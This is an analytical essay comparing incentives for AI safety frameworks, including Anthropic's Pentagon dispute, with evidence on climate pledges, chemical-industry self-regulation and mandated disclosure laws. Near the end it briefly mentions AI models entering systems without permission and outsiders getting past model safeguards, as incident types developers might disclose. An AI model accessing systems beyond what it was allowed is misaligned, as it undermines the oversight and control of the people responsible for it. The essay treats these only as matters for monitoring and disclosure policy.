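A large buyer could make safety commercially valuable by refusing to buy from developers that have no safety framework or outside audit. Tomei and colleagues recommend purchasing standards of this kind, but public examples involving frontier models are hard to find.

In January 2026 Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services. This is the Pentagon's best-known rule for AI suppliers, and it limits their say over safety. It penalises a developer that wants to decide which military uses its model is reliable enough for. A developer can still accept the clause and test its models for biological weapons risks, so the rule does not penalise safety frameworks as such.

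The Pentagon had granted Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and had approved Claude for the highest levels of cloud security for unclassified information. These checks concern how well a supplier protects government information, so a developer could pass them without ever measuring whether its model might help someone cause a catastrophe.

The September ruling may make some buyers warier of suppliers that impose limits. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) argues that the ruling widens what can count as a supply chain risk and leaves contractors less certain of their position. CCIA, a technology trade association, had supported Anthropic in the case, but a contractor that depends on Pentagon work now has an obvious reason to prefer a model whose developer is unlikely to get into a dispute with the Pentagon.

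### Why a refusal differs from a policy

Amodei knew the penalty and the deadline when he refused the Pentagon's terms on 26 February. A company indifferent to surveillance and autonomous weapons would have lost nothing by accepting them, so the refusal was a costly signal in Spence's sense. Most promises in a framework concern future models, and customers can't see whether a developer will keep those promises until it has something to lose by doing so.

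Anthropic's rewritten Responsible Scaling Policy, which dropped the old pledge to pause, took effect on 24 February, the day of Hegseth's ultimatum. The change had no visible effect on demand, and four days later Claude was the top app in the United States. Anthropic's refusal of the ultimatum was widely reported and easy to understand, while few customers are likely to have compared two versions of a long policy.

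The refusal was good evidence that Anthropic would give up revenue over two uses of Claude, but customers could learn little from it about the quality of the company's safeguards against biological weapons or misaligned models. Even the restrictions on those two uses were only contractual. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not directly see how the military used Claude.

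A company's willingness to refuse a powerful customer may make consumers trust it more, but it can also make that customer trust it less and deter it from buying. The appeals court accepted that the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic "might manipulate Claude's design" to block work the department considered necessary.

Refusals could become less informative if they turn out to be profitable. A careless developer that saw Claude's downloads double might start a public dispute over a contract it could easily afford to lose. Customers would then have to ask how much the company had risked. Anthropic risked a $200 million agreement and, by its own estimate, billions in other sales before it could know that new customers would more than make up for the losses.

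## Disclosure and pledges in other industries

AI developers have published safety frameworks for only about three years, which is too short a time to see whether they keep most of their promises. Companies in other industries have made public pledges since the 1980s, and governments have required some of them to publish records of pollution, injuries and data breaches. Researchers can therefore compare how investors reacted to a company's promise with what the company did afterwards.

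### Share prices after climate pledges

A climate pledge, like a pledge to pause AI development, is a voluntary promise to limit a harm that falls mostly on other people. The company sets its own target and can change it later. In *Corporate Green Pledges*, Bauer, Huber and colleagues (2026) used a language model to search 44,605 news articles about US companies from 2005 to 2023 for new, clear commitments to cut direct greenhouse gas emissions significantly. The model's labels agreed with those of human coders on 91% of a random sample of 1,000 articles. The researchers found 7,166 pledges and could match up to 5,603 of them with share prices.

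On the day of a pledge, the company's shares gained 0.14 to 0.21 percentage points more than expected. For a company's first pledge, the gain was about 0.33 points, or $33 million for a company worth $10 billion. Prices did not fall back over the next five trading days.

Part of this gain probably came from publicity. Environmental news that contained no pledge also raised share prices, by 0.06 to 0.11 points. Subtracting that effect leaves a gain of 0.07 to 0.10 points for pledges in general and 0.22 to 0.26 points for first pledges.

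Analysts did not raise their earnings forecasts after a pledge, so Bauer and colleagues think that the company's value rose because investors accepted a lower return. For a company whose cost of capital exceeds its growth rate by five percentage points, a fall of only about 1.7 basis points in the cost of capital would raise its value by 0.34%.

Bauer and colleagues also conclude that investors can tell strong pledges from weak ones. Shares rose significantly after pledges that described investment plans, but not after the 587 pledges that gave no specific plan, which fits the theory of cheap talk. However, the two effects in the main comparison were 0.15 and 0.04 points, and the difference of 0.11 has a standard error of about the same size, so chance could easily explain it.

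*The Impact of Voluntary Carbon Goal Announcements on Stock Returns* found a larger gain. Across 188 announcements by US companies between 2018 and 2024, the average abnormal return was 0.65% over five days, or about $490 million per company. Investors responded more when press coverage emphasised the effect on the business, though this difference shrank over the years. The gain was also larger for companies with higher emissions, according to UConn Today's *UConn Business Researchers Discover Voluntary Corporate Climate Goals Are Viewed Favorably*. The five-day return can also reflect unrelated news, and a company can choose a good week for its announcement.

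Investors reacted less favourably to pledges in the oil and gas industry. *An Analysis of Carbon Reduction Pledges of the U.S. Oil and Gas* (Desai, Lam and colleagues, 2023) found that they reacted more negatively to a net-zero pledge if no board committee monitored progress or if managers' pay did not depend on cutting emissions. Both arrangements create greater consequences for the people who made a pledge if they break it. But the sample is small. According to Columbia Business School, only 18 of the 69 companies studied had made a net-zero pledge, and another 14 had announced other large cuts.

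### Whether companies kept their climate pledges

Five years after their first pledge, companies in Bauer and colleagues' data emitted about 14% less than companies that had made none. Five estimates using other methods put the gap between 5% and 10%, and only one of them was statistically significant. The economists do not claim that pledges caused the cuts, since a company may announce a plan it had already decided to carry out. Whether pledges cause cuts matters to a government that hopes to rely on them, but not to an investor who only wants to predict emissions.

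Investors did not always reward the industries that later cut their emissions. Emissions fell most in energy, by roughly half, and in utilities, by more than 40%. Chemical companies had the largest share-price gain from a first pledge, about 1.3%, but their emissions did not clearly fall.

Bolton and Kacperczyk found in *Firm Commitments* that companies worldwide that commit to cutting their emissions do go on to reduce them. But cleaner companies were more likely to commit, so the effect on total corporate emissions was small. In the United States, by contrast, Bauer and colleagues found that large and heavily polluting companies pledged more often. Outside validation may help, as Coqueret, Giroux and Qiu (2026), in *The anatomy of decarbonizing firms*, link larger cuts to "science-based targets", which an independent body checks against climate research.

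Many current climate targets look doubtful. *Emission Impossible* (Jones, 2026) reports that 84% of companies in the S&P 500 had a climate target by 2025. Of those with a target for direct emissions, 58% reported emissions that had stayed flat or risen since 2021. These companies may still meet later deadlines, but only 24% of the sustainability executives polled were confident about most of their goals. More than half named cost or competing uses of capital as a likely reason to delay or adjust a target.

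AI is one of those competing uses. Google's electricity demand rose by 37% in 2025 as it built data centres, and Amazon's emissions from purchased electricity rose by 34%. Jones also shows that reported emissions depend heavily on how they are measured. Nvidia reported no emissions from purchased electricity under a method that counts renewable energy contracts, although generating the grid power it used produced substantial emissions.

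In *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes* (2025), Jiang, Kim and Lu examined 1,041 companies worldwide whose emissions targets ended in 2020. Of these, 633 met their target, 88 missed it and 320 never reported the outcome. Among the non-reporting companies whose results the researchers could work out from emissions data, 63% would have missed their target. Finnair, for example, did not mention its 2020 target in that year's financial statements and set new targets for 2025 and 2045, according to Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025).

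Jiang and colleagues found no significant change in share prices, media sentiment, environmental ratings or shareholder proposals when companies missed a target. However, their test could have failed to detect a modest penalty. If a share's abnormal return over three days normally varies by about 3.5%, a study of 88 companies can reliably detect only an average fall of 1% or more.

Most investors may not have known about the failures. Newspapers and newswires covered only three of the 88, and all three companies had admitted the failure in their own reports. Headlines about the failures named two of the companies, FedEx and Kraft Heinz, and their shares then underperformed by 4.2% and 5.8% over about two weeks. Two cases are weak evidence, but they suggest that a company may suffer more for admitting a failure than for keeping quiet.

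When the same companies announced their targets, their media sentiment and environmental ratings improved, but their share prices did not rise. A company could therefore improve its reputation by announcing a target and later drop it without penalty.

In countries with environmental disclosure laws, 34% of companies let their target disappear, compared with 22% elsewhere. Jiang and colleagues suggest that companies under more pressure may prefer dropping a target to missing it in public. The comparison is rough because countries with such laws differ from the others in many ways.

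### A pledge without targets

In August 2019, 181 chief executives signed a statement by the Business Roundtable, an association of the heads of large US companies. They committed to delivering value to customers, employees, suppliers and communities as well as shareholders. The statement set no targets or dates, so it was unclear exactly what would count as breaking it.

Investors seem to have responded slightly favourably to the corporate-purpose statement. *Stock market response to the statement on the purpose of a corporation* (Glambosky, Jory and Ngo) examines 163 listed signatories and finds abnormal returns of 0.24% to 0.40%. Together the companies were worth $13.7 trillion, so the same percentage gain across all of them would amount to $33–55 billion. The signatories later bought back fewer of their own shares than comparable companies did, which the researchers interpret as a real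 shift away from shareholders. But all 163 companies signed on the same date, so any other news that week that favoured very large companies would have raised most of their share prices together. The sample therefore gives much less evidence than 163 separate announcements would.

The signatories' conduct does little to explain the gain. *Do Socially Responsible Firms Walk the Talk?* (Raghunandan and Rajgopal, 2024) found no evidence that the signatories treated stakeholders better than their peers did, before or after signing. They also broke environmental and labour laws more often than their peers.

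*CEOs’ Endorsements of Stakeholder Values* reports more favourable results. Signatories were slightly more likely than other listed companies to leave Russia after it invaded Ukraine in 2022, and they had better environmental, social and governance (ESG) scores. Rating agencies base such scores partly on companies' stated policies, so a company may score well because of its statements. Legal violations are a more direct measure of conduct, although regulators may inspect large companies more often.

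### The chemical industry's safety code

The US chemical industry's Responsible Care programme resembles AI safety frameworks in what it requires of companies. The industry's trade association started it in 1989, after a decade in which public opinion of chemical companies worsened sharply. An accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people in 1984. The programme lists more than 100 management practices, such as planning for emergencies and reducing waste, but each company chooses its own targets.

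Every member of the association had to adopt the programme, but members assessed their own progress, and the association had expelled nobody for falling short. A board member described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Part of the reason was that antitrust law limits the penalties competitors may impose on one another. AI developers who want to agree on a common pace face a similar obstacle.

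In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox (2000) compared members with non-members across 3,606 facilities between 1987 and 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted the same as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then compared each facility's emissions with the amount expected for its size and line of business.

Companies that polluted more than expected were more likely to be members, and members then improved more slowly than non-members. When King and Lenox instead compared each company with itself over time, joining or leaving made no significant difference. It is therefore safer to conclude that the programme did not speed up improvement than that it did harm. The rest of the industry improved faster after 1990, while members continued at their old pace. King and Lenox suggest that membership may have been a "smoke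 screen" that made careful and careless companies look alike and drew outsiders' attention to non-members.

Members may also have had harder problems to solve. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to allow for this with instrumental variables. This method relies on factors that affect whether a company joins but should not otherwise affect its pollution. One was whether the company had belonged to the association before the programme existed. Among 3,278 plants, those with participating owners released 15.9% more toxicity-weighted pollution than comparable plants. Pollution was falling by about 4% a year across the industry, so the gap was equivalent to almost four years of reductions.

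The programme seems to have worked better at preventing accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?* puts the cost of accidents to the US chemical industry at $3–5 billion a year. Its main estimate is that participation prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, a fall of 69%. A second method, which matched similar plants, gave a much smaller figure of 0.66 accidents.

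The contrast may arise because an explosion damages the company's own plant and injures its own workers, whereas much of the harm from routine pollution falls on the neighbours. The same code may have helped where the companies already had a reason to follow it. However, the two studies used different statistical instruments, and the gap between 0.66 and 3 shows how much the choice of method matters.

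The association later required every member to get independent certification. In *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, published by the Tuck School of Business, King himself considers the reformed programme a success and reports that members became more likely to have management systems that reduced toxic waste. But *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, which covers 1,460 facilities from 1995 to 2010, found that certification had no significant effect on accidents on average. The programme may already have prevented many accidents, leaving certifiers less to improve. Certifiers may also have checked procedures more than results.

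King adds that the programme raised chemical companies' share prices by calming public fears. If so, investors rewarded a programme whose members, at least in its first decade, polluted more than comparable companies, and a higher share price is weak evidence that a safety programme protects the public.

The nuclear power industry had a stronger arrangement. Its association inspected plants itself and twice passed its findings to the federal regulator, which ordered a shutdown in one case. The association did not need to impose penalties itself because it could call on the regulator to do so.

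### When the law requires disclosure

Since 1987, US manufacturers above a certain size have had to report how much of each listed toxic chemical every plant releases. The government publishes the figures in the Toxics Release Inventory. In *Pollution as News*, Hamilton (1995) studied more than 400 publicly traded companies and found that their shares fell by about 0.3% on average on the day the first figures came out in June 1989, a loss of $4.1 million per company.

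Konar and Cohen (1997), in *Information as Regulation*, followed the 40 companies whose share prices fell most and found that they later cut emissions more than others in their industries. This is one of the few studies to link disclosure, share prices and later conduct, but it does not prove that the price falls caused the cuts. King and Lenox found that heavy polluters tended to improve faster anyway, sometimes only because an unusually bad year had ended. Companies also estimated many of their own figures, so some of the reported cuts may have come from changes in how they calculated emissions.

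A 2010 law required mine owners registered with the SEC to include their safety records in their financial reports, although the same records were already on a government website. *The real effects of mandated information on social responsibility in financial reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2017) compared these owners' mines with those of other owners. Relative to the other mines, safety citations fell by 11%, injuries by 13%, and output per worker by about 0.9%.

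Since the injury records were already public, the law probably had its effect by drawing attention to them. An executive who signs a financial report has to look at the injury figures in it, and investors who would never search a mining regulator's website may read them too. The main weakness of this evidence is that the law followed the Massey Energy mine explosion, when listed mining companies may have been under more pressure than others to improve, even without the law.

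When a restaurant has poor hygiene, its customers bear the harm. In 1998 Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to display a hygiene grade in the window. *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) found that restaurants with an A earned 5.7% more than before, while those with a C earned about 1% less. Inspection scores rose, and hospital admissions for food-related illness fell by 20%.

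The evidence that hygiene grades change where people eat has held up better than the evidence that they reduce illness. For years people cited these grades as proof that disclosure protects the public. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, used better hospital data and found the same fall in illness in nearby counties that had not changed their grading. Southern California had recently had the largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history, so illness would have fallen anyway. Lenient grading may also explain some of the rise in scores, since many restaurants scored just above the minimum for an A.

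Data breach disclosure laws require companies to tell customers when someone steals their personal information. US states adopted these laws at different times. *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) compares identity theft in those states before and after adoption. Identity theft caused by breaches fell by 6.1% on average. The estimate relies on thefts that victims reported, and many victims never learn how a thief got their details.

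Listed companies also have to decide whether to tell investors about a cyberattack. *Do Firms Underreport Information on Cyber-Attacks?* (Amir, Levi and Livne, 2018) found that shares fell by about 0.7% in the month of an attack the company disclosed, but by about 3.6% when outsiders discovered one it had withheld. Companies probably withheld the worst attacks, so investors' reaction to the withholding itself explains only part of the gap. The result fits Dye's model, in which a company can hide bad news because investors do not know whether it has any. In the climate results, by contrast, companies that kept quiet about a missed target lost nothing, but outsiders are less likely to notice a missed target than a stolen database.

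### Ratings and the flow of money

In March 2016 the research company Morningstar began to rate mutual funds for sustainability, on a scale of one to five globes. The ratings covered funds holding more than $8 trillion. *Do Investors Value Sustainability?* (Hartzmark and Sussman, 2019) treats them as a natural experiment because they arrived without much warning. Over the next 11 months, funds with five globes attracted more than $24 billion, and funds with one globe lost more than $12 billion.

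Investors responded mainly to the highest and lowest ratings, and hardly at all to the three in between or to the detailed scores behind the globes. In a separate experiment, people expected funds with more globes to perform better, but Hartzmark and Sussman found no evidence that these funds did. Some investors therefore thought they would earn more from sustainable funds, rather than giving up money for the sake of sustainability.

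Gantchev, Giannetti and Li (2024), in *Sustainability or Performance?*, found that fund managers bought sustainable shares to improve their funds' globe ratings, but these purchases did badly and reduced the funds' returns. Investors eventually stopped responding to the ratings, and managers stopped trading to improve them.

Even while the money was moving, it probably had little influence on the companies the funds invested in, as Heath and colleagues' results for socially responsible funds suggest. Grades directly affected restaurants' revenue, but a polluter may be unaffected when its shares move from one fund to another.

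### Why some disclosures worked

Four features are more common in the disclosures that changed conduct: a measure that outsiders can compare, an independent check, a penalty, and a harm that falls on investors or customers. The table shows which of these each case has.

| Disclosure | Comparable measure | Independent check | Penalty | Who suffers the harm | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
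| Climate pledges | Partly | Sometimes | Rarely | Mainly the public | Emissions later lower, cause unclear |
| Business Roundtable statement | No | No | No | Other stakeholders | No clear improvement |
| Responsible Care, pollution | Not in the code | Not at first | None used | Mainly neighbours | Members no better, perhaps worse |
| Responsible Care, accidents | Not in the code | Not at first | None used | Owners, workers and neighbours | Fewer accidents, size uncertain |
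| Toxics Release Inventory | Yes | Limited | For not reporting | Mainly neighbours | Larger cuts where shares fell most |
| Mine-safety records | Yes | Government inspectors | Fines | Miners | 13% fewer injuries |
| Restaurant grades | Yes | County inspectors | Lost sales, closure | Customers | Sales shifted, health effect disputed |
| Data-breach laws | Partly | Limited | For not reporting | Customers | 6.1% less identity theft |
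| Morningstar globes | Yes | Outside rating company | Lost investment | Mainly the public | Money moved for a time |

No single feature explains the results. The Toxics Release Inventory affected share prices even though people living near the plants bore most of the harm, most likely because investors expected the figures to lead to lawsuits, clean-up costs and stricter rules. A law can therefore make shareholders pay for harm to other people.

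The features also tend to occur together. Mines have comparable records, government inspectors and fines, so we can't tell from that case alone which of them reduced injuries. Responsible Care comes closest to separating their effects, because the association added certification to an existing code, but the results were mixed.

### How AI safety frameworks compare

AI frameworks had few of these features at first but have since gained some. Each developer still sets its own capability thresholds and chooses its own tests, much as Responsible Care members chose their own targets. Investors can compare mines by their injury rates, but they can't compare developers by how close their models are to a dangerous threshold. Benchmark scores are easier to compare, and most of them measure what a model can do for its users.

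Independent checks are becoming more common. METR has reviewed part of Anthropic's risk report, and Illinois will require audits. The chemical industry's experience suggests that what auditors examine matters. An auditor who confirms that a developer followed its own procedures could miss that the procedures are too weak. Jones similarly writes that an outside accountant may confirm that a company's emissions figures are right while the company drifts further from its target.

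Legal penalties are small so far. California's maximum of $1 million per violation is less than the average company lost in market value on the day the first toxic release figures came out. The leading AI developers are worth hundreds of thousands of times that maximum. Investor lawsuits over misleading statements could cost more.

Developers' promises are also easy to revise. Jones divides changes to targets into technical corrections, revisions made because the original plan has become unrealistic, and retreats. Anthropic presented the end of its pledge to pause as a revision to an unrealistic plan, while some of its critics saw a retreat. They could dispute the change because Anthropic publishes old versions of its framework and a log of changes. By contrast, nearly a third of the companies in Jiang and colleagues' sample never reported how their targets had turned out, and the press did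 not notice.

The most serious problem with the comparison is that no AI system has yet caused a catastrophe of the kind that safety frameworks describe, whereas mines report injuries and factories report emissions every year. If each of ten developers had a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a catastrophe in any year, the chance of a decade without one would be about 90%. If better safeguards halved each developer's risk, it would be about 95%. Investors could therefore learn almost nothing from such a decade about whether the safeguards worked.

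Researchers also had thousands of companies to study in other industries. Too few listed AI developers have published safety frameworks for a study to detect a share price rise of about a third of one per cent, the effect of a first climate pledge.

More frequent events could serve as a proxy for catastrophes, as safety citations do for deaths in mines. Developers could report how often outsiders get past a model's safeguards, a model enters systems without permission, or someone tries to steal its weights. Anthropic's prospectus described four cases of unauthorised access. If every developer included a standard version of that disclosure in its financial reports, the practice would resemble what the law requires for mine safety.

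Such counts would make a developer that monitors its models closely appear more dangerous than one that does not, because it would find more incidents. Mining records mostly avoid this problem because government inspectors visit every underground mine at least four times a year, so an owner cannot improve its record simply by looking less carefully. AI developers do not yet receive comparable inspections.
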